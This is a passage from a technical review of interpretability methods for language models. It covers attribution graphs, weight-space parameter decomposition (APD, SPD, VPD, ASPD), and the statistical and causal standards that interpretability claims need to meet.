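Ameisen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that the method is still useful. They treat a graph as a source of hypotheses, which they test by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model. Such tests supported mechanisms for planning, multilingual processing and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this view, a graph can help even if it omits most of the computation, as long as interventions support the part it shows.

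Guo and colleagues similarly consider discovery scores useful for finding candidates but not for predicting what an intervention will do. A feature can be useful for editing a model without being perfectly selective. Marks and colleagues made a profession classifier generalise better by ablating features that a person had judged irrelevant, such as those related to gender. Several groups have since built their own versions of attribution graphs. In an overview of this work on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features, researchers encourage the field to apply existing tools to practical problems and use that experience to guide new methods.

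This defence works best for exploration, where a wrong hypothesis wastes only the time needed to test it, and it depends on how demanding the tests are. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together, checked whether the effects went in the expected direction, and used the layer where the intervention worked best. Such tests give reasonable evidence that a group of features influences a behaviour, but they do not establish that each feature has the exact effect shown in the graph, or that changing it would leave other concepts unchanged. Mueller and colleagues found side effects only because they measured concepts they had not tried to change.

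## Splitting weights into separately removable parts

A feature describes a model's activations at one point, but it doesn't show which weights produced it or which respond to it. Parameter decomposition addresses this by splitting the weights themselves.

Splitting weights into removable parts rests on an assumption about how models store what they learn. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argue that even if a model stores the fact that the sky is blue in weights scattered over several layers, a single piece of the model's weights should account for that fact. Changing that piece should change the output on prompts that call for the fact, and deleting it should have no effect on any other prompt.

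### Weights as a sum of pieces

The simplest piece is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, u and v. Its output is u scaled by the dot product of v and the input.

Suppose a weight matrix W doubles the first coordinate of its input and triples the second. W is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one for each coordinate. On the input (1, 0), the output is (2, 0) with or without the second piece. On the input (1, 1), the output is (2, 3), and removing either piece would change it. A large matrix may similarly contain thousands of pieces but need only a few of them on any one input.

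Infinitely many other sums give the same matrix, so Braun and colleagues look for pieces with three properties:

- The pieces add up to the original weights. Braun and colleagues call this faithfulness, but it is stricter than circuit faithfulness, because different weights can produce the same behaviour.
- The model needs as few pieces as possible on each input.
- Each piece is as simple as possible, which means that it involves few directions and few layers.

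### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues' version is attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each piece affects the output. It then runs the model with only the k pieces with the largest estimates and trains them to reproduce the original output. Two further losses make the pieces add up to the original weights and keep each one simple.

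Each APD piece is as large as the whole network, so 100 pieces take 100 times the memory. The researcher also has to choose k in advance, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of what a piece does.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) addresses these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Small trained networks predict which pieces the model needs on each input, so researchers don't have to choose k. Training then removes random amounts of the other pieces and penalises any change in the output.

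The two versions gave different results on a toy network that uses 50 neurons to approximate 100 simple functions. APD split the network's output matrix into about 100 pieces, roughly one per function. SPD split it into 50 rank-one pieces that were nearly always active together, which suggests that the matrix is one mechanism. The SPD paper attributes APD's result to a poor choice of k. In another toy network with known mechanisms, SPD's pieces were almost exactly the right size, while APD's were about 10% too small.

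Bushnaq and colleagues published the third version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), in May 2026. They had found that random removals seldom include the most damaging combinations. When a decomposition was trained with random removals alone, a deliberate search could find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random guesses. VPD therefore includes such a search in training.

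| | APD | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of one piece | The whole network | One rank-one matrix | One rank-one matrix |
| How it identifies the pieces an input needs | Gradient estimates and a fixed k | A small trained network for each piece | One trained transformer for all pieces |
| What training tests | The selected pieces alone | Random removals | Random and deliberately damaging removals |
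| Models in the paper | Toy networks | Toy networks | A 67M-parameter language model |

### Importance values and masks

At each token position, VPD gives every piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the piece has to stay, and 0 means a researcher should be able to remove any amount of it. To test these predictions, training multiplies each piece by a mask

**m = g + (1 − g) × r,**

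where r is any number from 0 to 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The masked matrix is

**W′ = m₁ × piece 1 + m₂ × piece 2 + … + m_Δ × Δ.**

The remainder, Δ, is W minus the sum of the pieces. Including it makes the total equal W when every mask is 1. Its importance is defined as 0, so the model should work equally well without it.

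The central requirement is that, on a given input, the model with W′ gives approximately the same output as the model with W for every choice of the r values. Setting every r to 1 gives the original model, and setting every r to 0 removes as much as the importance values allow.

### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose that on some input the output is 5 + m_A − m_B. Piece A adds 1, piece B subtracts 1, and everything else contributes 5.

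| Mask on A | Mask on B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.5 |

Removing both pieces leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both must have an importance of 1 to keep the output at exactly 5. If only A has an importance of 1, the output can still vary between 5 and 6 as B's mask changes. If both have an importance of 0.9, the output can differ from 5 by at most 0.1. Training might settle on such values, trading a small error for slightly lower importance.

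The result also depends on how the weights are grouped. If A and B were a single piece with one mask, they would always shrink together and the output would stay at 5. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD is stricter than necessary because it tests rank-one pieces separately, even when several belong to one larger mechanism and clustering would later combine them.

### The five losses

No one can test every combination of masks, so VPD approximates the requirement during training. Its loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

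| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when r is random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when a search picks r to do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | High importance values |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that are important at many token positions |
| Remainder size | A large Δ |

Without the importance term, the importance network could give every piece a value of 1. Only Δ would then change, and the decomposition would not show which pieces an input needs. The penalty on each importance value g is g raised to a power p, which falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. For a piece with an importance of 0.1, the penalty rises from 0.01 to about 0.40, so the term gets closer to a count of the pieces with nonzero importance.

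The frequency term discourages a single rank-one piece from doing two unrelated jobs on different inputs. Splitting such a piece in two would not reduce the importance penalty, since one of the new pieces would be important whenever the old piece was. The frequency term grows roughly as s × log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of positions in a batch at which a piece is important. One piece important at 200 positions gives 1,530, while two pieces important at 100 positions each give a total of 1,332, so splitting the piece lowers the loss.

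The adversarial search adjusts the r values by gradient ascent to increase the error. Restarting the search on every batch would require a lot of compute, so it continues from its previous values and takes three steps per training step.

### The lookup-table argument

A decomposition can reveal nothing about the model even if its important pieces reproduce the output on their own. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an example. It has one piece of weights for each text in the dataset, made to give the right output on that text, with an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. A last piece, which is never important, makes all the pieces add up to the original weights.

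Someone could make a set of pieces without looking inside the model, by storing its output for each text in a separate piece. On every text, the single important piece would reproduce the output perfectly. The full requirement rules this out because the output must also stay the same when any of the other pieces are left on, and thousands of unrelated pieces would disrupt it.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the model needs one set of pieces on one text and another set on a second. A model that contains both sets should then give nearly the right output on both texts, because the requirement allows the extra pieces on each text to be on or off. Researchers could start with explanations of single prompts and build up to an account of a whole behaviour.

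Bushnaq and colleagues found some evidence that the requirement prevents needless splitting. When they repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many available pieces, the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. Of the features in a small transcoder, 57.0% had more than one close match in a larger one, while 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD decomposition had more than one in the largest.

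### Why complete robustness may be too strict

Bushnaq and colleagues do not want the requirement to be absolute. In theoretical models of superposition, a network contains more small circuits than neurons, and each idle circuit adds a little noise. The noise mostly cancels, so it makes sense to call the idle circuits unneeded. But an unrestricted search would remove every idle circuit that pushes the output down and keep every one that pushes it up, so the noise would no longer cancel.

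For example, suppose 100 idle circuits each add 0.01 to the output and another 100 each subtract 0.01. With a random mask on each circuit, the total typically differs from zero by about 0.04, but the worst choice of masks makes it differ by 1. A method that ruled out this worst case would have to count all 200 circuits as important on every input.

Bushnaq and colleagues would rather detect removals that cause damage across many texts. Deleting a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, is unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated sentence, and if it does, only that sentence is affected. Their evaluation therefore requires the search to use the same r values for every text in a batch. They suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if it withstands the removals researchers are likely to make. They do not know how much robustness is needed before explanations of single prompts can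 be safely combined.

### The test on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. At each token position, 205 pieces, or about 2% of the live ones, had an importance above zero.

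The importance network is much larger than the model it describes. Its reported dimensions imply about 540 million weights, and it can use later tokens that the language model has not yet received. The short list of pieces for each position therefore depends on a large network that the method does not explain.

To test the decomposition, the researchers measured the model's loss, or average prediction error, without Δ and with different masks on the pieces. They also estimated the "compute recovered", which is how far into its original training the model was when it first reached the same loss.

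| Pieces in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every piece with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Every piece with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each piece scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Every piece with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

If the requirement held exactly, random masks would give the same loss as the original model, and so would keeping only the pieces with importance above zero. Instead, random masks raise the loss, and removing all the supposedly unneeded pieces raises it further, so these pieces still contribute something together. Small differences in loss matter at this stage of training. A model with a loss of 2.94 is about as good as the original was after 12% of its training. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite 10% for replacing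 a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, though they caution that the percentages may not be comparable across models.

The adversarial test gave much worse results. The researchers searched for damaging removals and measured the KL divergence between the altered model's predictions and the original's.

| Search steps | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
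| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore worse than uniform guessing, even though the search removed only pieces rated as partly or wholly unneeded.

The argument about noise does not fully excuse this result, because the search had to use one set of r values for all 128 texts in the batch and could not tailor the removals to each text. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that much greater robustness is probably achievable. For now, random removals cause a moderate loss of accuracy, but a researcher cannot assume that any particular combination is safe to remove until it has been tested.

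### Comparison with transcoders

In the same model, Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders as replacements for all four MLP layers. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less for a given number of active units, whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or total parameters.

The comparison favoured VPD because it is trained on the model's final output, while transcoders are usually trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's overall advantage disappeared. How well the transcoders performed then depended on whether the test matched their training. Some were trained on clean inputs from the original model, some on inputs containing errors from earlier transcoders, and some with only one layer replaced at a time. The table shows the increase in loss for transcoders that each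 replace a single MLP.

| Training | Matching test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders, inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD has no matching test in this sense, so its row gives the range over all three tests. The best transcoders beat it under the conditions they were trained for but did much worse under others. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of reproducing what each MLP does. VPD trains under many combinations of removals, which may explain why its results barely change across the tests.

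VPD was trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million each, although VPD also had to decompose the attention layers. The comparison is better evidence that VPD is consistent than that it is more accurate.

### Redundant mechanisms can disappear

Parameter decomposition can omit a backup for the same reason that learned masks drop one branch of an OR. Giving A an importance of 1 and its backup B an importance of 0 meets the requirement exactly, and a higher value for B would only increase the penalty. Trained models show self-repair, so this could affect real decompositions.

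*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) examines this problem in a version of the method that takes less compute. Its targeted decomposition looks only for the pieces that a model needs on chosen inputs, and leaves all other weights in one large remainder. On the chosen inputs, the model must still produce its output without the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays on, and training discourages the pieces from being important unless the model uses them there. A backup that is rated as unneeded during training goes into the remainder, where a researcher is unlikely to notice it.

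They tested for this by removing each piece twice, first from the full model and then from a model that contained only the active pieces. If a hidden backup compensates for the missing piece, the removal should do little damage in the full model and more in the reduced one. They flagged a piece if removing it increased the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the reduced one. The test can only detect backups that compensate almost completely, so it applies to a small fraction of pieces.

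To check that the test worked, the researchers built a model with a known backup. The model has two attention layers and must copy a number from one position to the next. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each layer learned to do the whole task alone. The decomposition missed many of the attention pieces, and the test flagged many of the pieces the decomposition found as having a backup in the remainder. This shows that the failure can occur, but the researchers designed the model to make it likely.

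They also decomposed the part of Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model that handles CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces diverged from the original by about 0.6 on CSS and by at least 2 on every other language they tried. By that measure, the pieces capture much of what the model does with CSS. But the redundancy test also flagged some of them, which Vigouroux and Sharkey treat as preliminary evidence that the decomposition missed backups.

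Redundancy did not appear to be a problem in a narrower task. In a 12-layer model, they decomposed the weights used to complete "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", and the test showed no sign of missing pieces. When they swapped the output directions within two pairs of pieces, the model completed the numpy import with "pd" and the pandas import with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. Training had not optimised the pieces for such a swap, so this is good evidence that they perform the function the decomposition assigns to them.

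One reply to the redundancy objection is that a full decomposition keeps all the weights, so the backup's weights must still be somewhere in the total and may count as important on other inputs. This reply is weaker for the targeted version, which leaves such weights in the remainder. It also does not help a researcher who wants to erase a fact, because removing every piece rated important could leave a working copy behind. Vigouroux and Sharkey note that nobody has solved this problem for full decompositions either.

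### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

A second objection concerns the assumption that the weights of separate mechanisms add up. Consider a network with three mechanisms, A, B and C. If a researcher can switch them off in any combination, there must be a suitable set of weights for each case. Call these θ_ABC for the intact network, θ_AB for the network without C, θ_A for the network with only A, and so on. Parameter decomposition also assumes that

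**θ_ABC = θ_AB + θ_C = θ_A + θ_B + θ_C,**

and likewise for the other combinations.

The first condition can hold without the second. Suppose a particular weight has to be 2 when any one mechanism works alone, 3.5 when any two work together and 5 when all three do. Every combination has a definite set of weights, but each mechanism's piece would have to be 2, and three such pieces add up to 6, not 5.

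Activation functions could cause such mismatches. Suppose a neuron subtracts 1 from its input and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative, and B supplies a constant input of 1. If A has a weight of 2, an incoming signal of 1 produces an output of 2. Without B, A would need a weight of 3 to produce the same output, so its share of the joint weights differs from the weight it would need on its own.

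VPD can partly avoid this problem because only the unneeded pieces have to be removable. In the neuron example, it can count B as important whenever A is, so A never has to work without B. But if many mechanisms depend on one another like this, the list of important pieces grows and the decomposition explains less.

Some matrices should not be split by feature. Suppose a matrix multiplies every two-dimensional vector by 5, and the model uses it to carry three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Three pieces that each multiply one feature by 5 would add up to a matrix that multiplies everything by 7.5. Shrinking the pieces to fix the total would make each of them too weak on its own. A researcher also cannot switch off one feature while keeping the other two, because any matrix that multiplies two of these directions by 5 also multiplies the third by 5.

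The reasonable answer is to treat the whole matrix as one mechanism, and SPD did so in a similar test. Its toy network represented five features in two dimensions and passed them through a matrix that left them unchanged. SPD could have split that matrix into as many as 20 pieces but used only two, which together equalled the original.

It is still unclear whether mechanisms add up in the weights of large models. The toy networks that represent features in superposition are an easy case, because each feature has its own column of weights. In the 67M-parameter model, the pieces add up to nearly the original weights, but training requires this and Δ makes up the difference, so the sum is weak evidence that the pieces are separate mechanisms. The masking tests are more informative, but their results were mixed.

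Even when the pieces sum exactly to the original weights, their effects may not add up, because two pieces can still interact inside an MLP neuron. Bushnaq and colleagues use gradients to trace connections between pieces, and acknowledge that the resulting graphs leave out such interactions. They found preliminary signs that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, and speculate that training the pieces to be removable discourages complicated ones.

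### Tying pieces to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai gave up both of these constraints in *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026) to decompose larger models. Their method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), pairs each rank-one piece with one learned feature of the residual stream. The piece is on at tokens where that feature is active and off at all others.

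ASPD trains the active pieces to reproduce the output of their own weight matrix and the features to reproduce the residual stream. The pieces do not have to add up to the original weights, and inactive pieces are never switched on during training to test their effect. The method therefore has no direct protection against the lookup-table problem. In return, each matrix gets a training signal at its own output, which does not have to pass back through all the later layers.

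Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. In the first test, they gave a language model several texts that activated a piece and one that didn't, and asked it to identify the one that didn't. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the second, they chose a feature, deleted the pieces that affected it most, and measured what share of the total change in features occurred in the chosen one. They compared this with the share after deleting the same number of random pieces.

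| Model | Odd one found, ASPD | Odd one found, VPD | Share relative to random, ASPD | Share relative to random, VPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 6.7 | 0.9 |

ASPD's pieces were easier to interpret and better targets for editing, but they could not be used to control features separately. Even in Qwen-3-8B, only 5.3% of the total change was in the chosen feature, and in Gemma-2-2B it was 1.3%. Some side effects are expected because the edit deletes a piece at every token, including tokens where its switch was off.

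VPD's low scores may be partly due to the settings used in these experiments, since Bushnaq and colleagues report that VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting its sparsity automatically and ignoring low importance values, but neither change brought its scores close to ASPD's on the two larger models.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the removal losses were useful, using a version of VPD with ASPD's local training signal. Without those losses, its pieces became harder to interpret in GPT-2 small but slightly easier in the other two models. Edits became less precise in all three. In Qwen-3-8B, the share of the change that fell on the chosen feature dropped from 2.1% to 0.1%. Training for removability seems to help with editing here, although adding random removals to a transcoder-style decomposition made most of its scores worse. Cao and colleagues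 still consider removability valuable, but they are unsure whether large models can be split into removable pieces.

Finally, they applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small and looked for the IOI circuit. They found a piece in duplicate-token head 3.0 and another in induction head 5.5 that both feed S-inhibition head 8.6, consistent with the published circuit. Deleting two pieces from the weights that control where head 8.6 attends greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. Some pieces were broader than the roles in the circuit. For example, one piece in head 5.5 responded to a token after any name, although the task depends on the token after "John".

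## Choosing tests that support the claim

The tests a researcher needs depend on the claim. If a weight decomposition misses a backup mechanism for recalling a fact, the researcher may still be right that removing certain weights changes the model's answers, but would be wrong to say that the model no longer holds the fact.

### Five claims and the runs they need

Most statements about mechanisms make one or more of five claims. The table gives the fewest runs that can support each claim on one prompt or pair of prompts.

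| Claim | Fewest runs | Independence assumption left untested | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| This component matters here | Two: intact, and with the component ablated | The effect would be the same if other components were in a different state | The effect disappears with another uninformative replacement value |
| It is enough to restore the behaviour | Three: clean, corrupted, and corrupted with the component's clean activation | The effect does not rely on what the corrupted prompt leaves in place | The readout stays near its corrupted value |
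| Its effect stays the same when another part changes | Four: every combination of the two outputs, clean or changed | No third component alters the effect | The effect changes by more than a limit set in advance |
| This set is the whole mechanism | Two for each subset of the set: remove it from the circuit and from the full model | Components outside the set do not cancel one another's effects | Some removal affects the circuit and the model differently |
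| The finding holds on new prompts | The original runs, on prompts that played no part in the search | Components work together in the same way on prompts outside the sample | The effect disappears on a type of prompt that the claim covers |

Because a backup can hide an effect, two runs are not enough to show that a component is unimportant. The researcher also has to ablate it together with likely backups or hold those backups at their clean outputs.

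Restoring a behaviour by patching one component shows one way to produce it. Patching another component might work equally well, and the clean run might not need the one that was patched. Failure to restore the behaviour is also weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. S-inhibition head 8.6, for example, had a low denoising score even though it plays a role in the behaviour.

The four-point test sets the outputs of both components, A and B. It can therefore show that the effect of B's output does not depend on A, but not that B works independently of A.

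Researchers cannot test every subset of a large set of components to confirm that the set is the whole mechanism. For the 26-head IOI circuit, the completeness test would take 2 × 2²⁶ runs per prompt, or about 134 million. Researchers can instead remove random subsets, search for damaging ones (the published circuit failed this test), and report the removals for which the circuit passed the test.

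### When the prompts change

Even small changes in wording can make a circuit unfaithful. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 pairs neither did.

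Similar structure was a poor guide to whether circuits would transfer. The median edge overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer at all. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two groups, depending on the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups.

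A circuit can still help predict where an ability will fail. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) takes the circuit that models use for sums written in digits and checks whether they also use it for sums written in words. Models that did not use it almost always got the answer wrong, but using it did not guarantee a right answer.

Researchers also need prompts on which the finding should *not* hold. According to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks, while circuits made of neurons are specific to their task. Ablating a circuit of whole components may therefore damage abilities the researcher didn't measure, just as steering one feature can change several concepts.

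### Matching the wording to the evidence

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that many findings fail to generalise because researchers draw causal conclusions that their evidence doesn't support. They use Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question and illustrate them with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | What a researcher can say | What remains unsupported |
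|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations at a layer predict refusal | A classifier can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing those activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | On one prompt that got past the safeguards, a certain change would have produced a refusal | The change would have worked in that run | The change would work on other prompts |

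Evidence at one level does not support a claim at a higher level, and evidence at the right level may still fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Similarly, redundant and irrelevant components can look the same until someone ablates several together.

Applying a result to new prompts requires a further argument that these prompts do not differ from the old ones in any way that alters the effect. Causal researchers call this transportability. A change of sentence template may alter the effect even when the task looks the same to a person.

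The distinction between intervention and counterfactual is less sharp for a neural network than for a patient. A doctor can't give one patient both treatments at the same moment, but a researcher can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed. This makes it easy to test a claim about a specific change on a specific prompt. Testing is difficult when the claim is about a concept, such as honesty, or doesn't specify which other components should stay fixed.

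Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often wording goes beyond the evidence. The language model Claude Opus 4.5, with human oversight, rated 186 claims from 50 papers. Of the 185 claims with a valid score, 53.5% used words that a reader could take as a stronger claim than the method supports, such as "the circuit" for a set of components found by patching.

That percentage is uncertain, since seven language models that rated the same claims separately produced figures from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also classify the word "encodes" inconsistently, as a counterfactual claim in their rating guide but as an association in their checklist for authors. The study is better evidence that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous than that half the field's claims are overstated, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to call the findings unreliable.

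One objection is that interpretability only has to be useful, so success on well-chosen practical tasks should be enough. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success carries over to other tasks only if it rules out explanations that would pass the chosen tasks but fail elsewhere. The objection seems reasonable for a tool with one fixed use, but it is weaker for a safety measure that has to work on attacks nobody has yet tried.

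### What a statistical guarantee covers

Even a correctly worded claim rests on a limited number of runs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, calculates how far the result could be from the average over a whole population of possible runs. Each trial draws two things at random:

- an input, such as a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, from a stated distribution of inputs
- an intervention, such as a set of components to patch, from a stated distribution of interventions

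The trial produces a score between 0 and 1. For denoising, this is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch restores:

**score = (patched readout − corrupted readout) / (clean readout − corrupted readout),**

with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. The guarantee is a range that, with 95% confidence, contains the population average throughout the experiment. Researchers can therefore check the results after every trial and stop whenever they like, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval.

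With 2,000 trials, a simple interval has a margin of 0.030 if the researcher fixes the number of trials in advance, but 0.070 if the researcher may check at any time. Asiaee's preferred method accounts for how much the scores vary, which reduced the margin to about 0.005 on the IOI task. There, restoring 3 heads recovered an average of 0.964 of the behaviour, and restoring 13 recovered 0.972. These results are precise evidence about whether the heads are enough to produce the behaviour, but they don't show whether either set is the whole mechanism.

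The guarantee also depends on which interventions the researcher samples. Asiaee trained a network with 512 units in its second hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, then made a smaller version that kept 256 of those units. Each trial replaced some of the 256 activations in both networks with their values on another image, then checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

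A typical trial swaps about 26 units at 10% and 128 at 50%. The 10% distribution can also swap 128 units, but so rarely that these cases have almost no effect on the average. A guarantee of 99% agreement under mild swaps therefore doesn't rule out frequent failure under severe ones.

Tests can miss rare combinations in the same way. If each trial ablates each head in GPT-2 small independently with a probability of 5%, all three name movers are ablated together in only 1 trial in 8,000. If the behaviour fails completely in those trials and never in the others, the average score is still above 0.9998. If every trial ablates only one head, the combination never occurs, so running more trials cannot reveal the failure.

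Researchers can sample suspected failures more often without changing the target, as long as they reweight the results. If they try an intervention ten times as often as the stated distribution would, each trial of it counts a tenth as much. This did not reduce the number of trials needed in Asiaee's tests. Random sampling took a median of 88 trials to show that a poor explanation fell short, while a sampler that learned from past failures took 118. To certify a good explanation, random sampling took 1,217 trials and the learning sampler took 3,800.

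Asiaee recommends reporting both distributions, the score and the full range, and correcting for any selection. For example, a researcher who tests 144 heads and reports the best one could allow each test an error rate of 0.05/144, or about 0.00035. Asiaee also acknowledges that no such guarantee can show that the score measures the right thing.

### Comparing and reporting patching experiments

Researchers sometimes compare two patching designs, such as changing one component at a time and changing two together, to see which can detect more. Kadu and colleagues describe two ways this comparison can mislead.

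One way to make the comparison misleading is to push activations further in one design than in the other, as the study's single-component patches did at first. Suppose a cubic term equals 1 at the other prompt's activation, where the joint patches stopped. The single-component patches went 1.5 times as far, where the term equals 1.5³, or about 3.4. The study averaged the square of this term, which is about 11.4 at that point. The single-component design can therefore look more sensitive only because its patches go further.

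A comparison of test designs can mislead if the summary of each component's output is chosen on the same data used to score the designs. Kadu and colleagues reduced each component's output to one number, and in one analysis chose that number to make the link between two components look strong. They then compared two designs, one that let the later component recompute and one that held it fixed, and each seemed to detect something the other missed. But in GPT-2, part of the choice of number depended on at most 16 examples in a 768-dimensional space, so much of the difference between the designs could have come from the fitting procedure. Choosing the summary on separate prompts avoids this problem.

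They recommend that researchers:

1. State which kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will summarise each component before using readouts to adjust either, and record what they decided before and after seeing the data.
2. Record the internal states that each intervention produces, as well as the readouts, because these states determine which explanations the experiment can tell apart.
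3. Use the same range of changes in every design. If this isn't possible, repeat the comparison without the more extreme changes and report any remaining differences.
4. Check a fitted model against joint runs that it has not seen before trusting its error margins, and keep evidence that an interaction exists separate from estimates of its size.
5. Run the four-point test before saying that an effect carries over. Name the states tested, the method of averaging and the limits, measure numerical noise by rerunning the model, and call the result unresolved if noise could explain it.
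6. Allow for measurements that vary by different amounts or share prompts, and count heads, prompts or templates as the independent cases instead of individual runs.

Their own data show why the fourth recommendation is needed. A model fitted to single-component runs rejected additivity in 26 of 31 runs on IOI circuit heads and in none of 28 control runs, but this difference depended on the noise assumption. Under five other noise assumptions, the model also rejected additivity in 8 to 16 of the control runs.

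### An invented case: removing a fact

This example and its numbers are invented. An investigator wants to remove from a model the fact that the Atomium is in Brussels. They suspect an MLP layer, A, and later test a deeper one, B. The readout is the logit of "Brussels" minus the logit of "Antwerp", averaged over 50 sentences such as "The Atomium is in the city of".

| Ablated | Average readout | Right answers, 50 sentences | Right answers, 50 direct questions | Right answers, 200 unrelated facts |
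|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0 | 49 | 48 | 190 |
| A | 1.5 | 3 | 29 | 186 |
| B | 5.8 | 49 | 47 | 187 |
| A and B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 124 |

The investigator first ablates A and tests only the sentences. Correct answers fall from 49 to 3, and the model now usually answers Paris. This result supports the claim that ablating A stops the model from completing most of these sentences correctly. It does not show that the fact is gone, because the model still gives Brussels a logit 1.5 higher than Antwerp's.

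Without A, the model still correctly answers 29 of 50 direct questions, such as "Which city would you visit to see the Atomium?", so the fact is still available. The investigator then ablates B, which lowers the readout by 0.2 when A is intact and by 1.4 when A is ablated. The separate effects of ablating A and B add up to 4.7, but ablating both together lowers the readout by 5.9, so B provides a second route that matters more when A is missing. The investigator revises the claim to "A and B both support recall of this fact, and B partly compensates for the loss of A."

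With both ablated, the model answers only 1 of the 100 Atomium prompts correctly, but it also loses 66 of the 190 unrelated facts that it knew. Ablating A or B alone did little damage to those facts, so checking each component separately would have missed the side effect. The investigator has to write: "Ablating A and B almost eliminates recall of this fact on the tested prompts, but it also removes about a third of other facts."

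To test whether the fact is gone or only inaccessible, the investigator keeps A and B ablated and briefly retrains the rest of the model on facts that don't mention the Atomium. The model now answers 35 of the 100 prompts correctly and does not answer "Brussels" for made-up landmarks. The remaining weights must still have held some information about the Atomium, so the investigator can claim only that the ablations suppressed the fact, not that they removed it.

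### Second routes and suppressed facts in real models

Real models also have more than one way to retrieve a fact. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) tested 2,000 factual prompts in each of two models in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They passed the representation of a prompt's subject, the person or thing it is about, through a few chosen layers and gave the skipped layers between them activations from a prompt about a different subject. After finding one set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer, they searched again with deeper layers allowed and found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of prompts in Llama 3.1 8B and 82.7% in Qwen3 8B.

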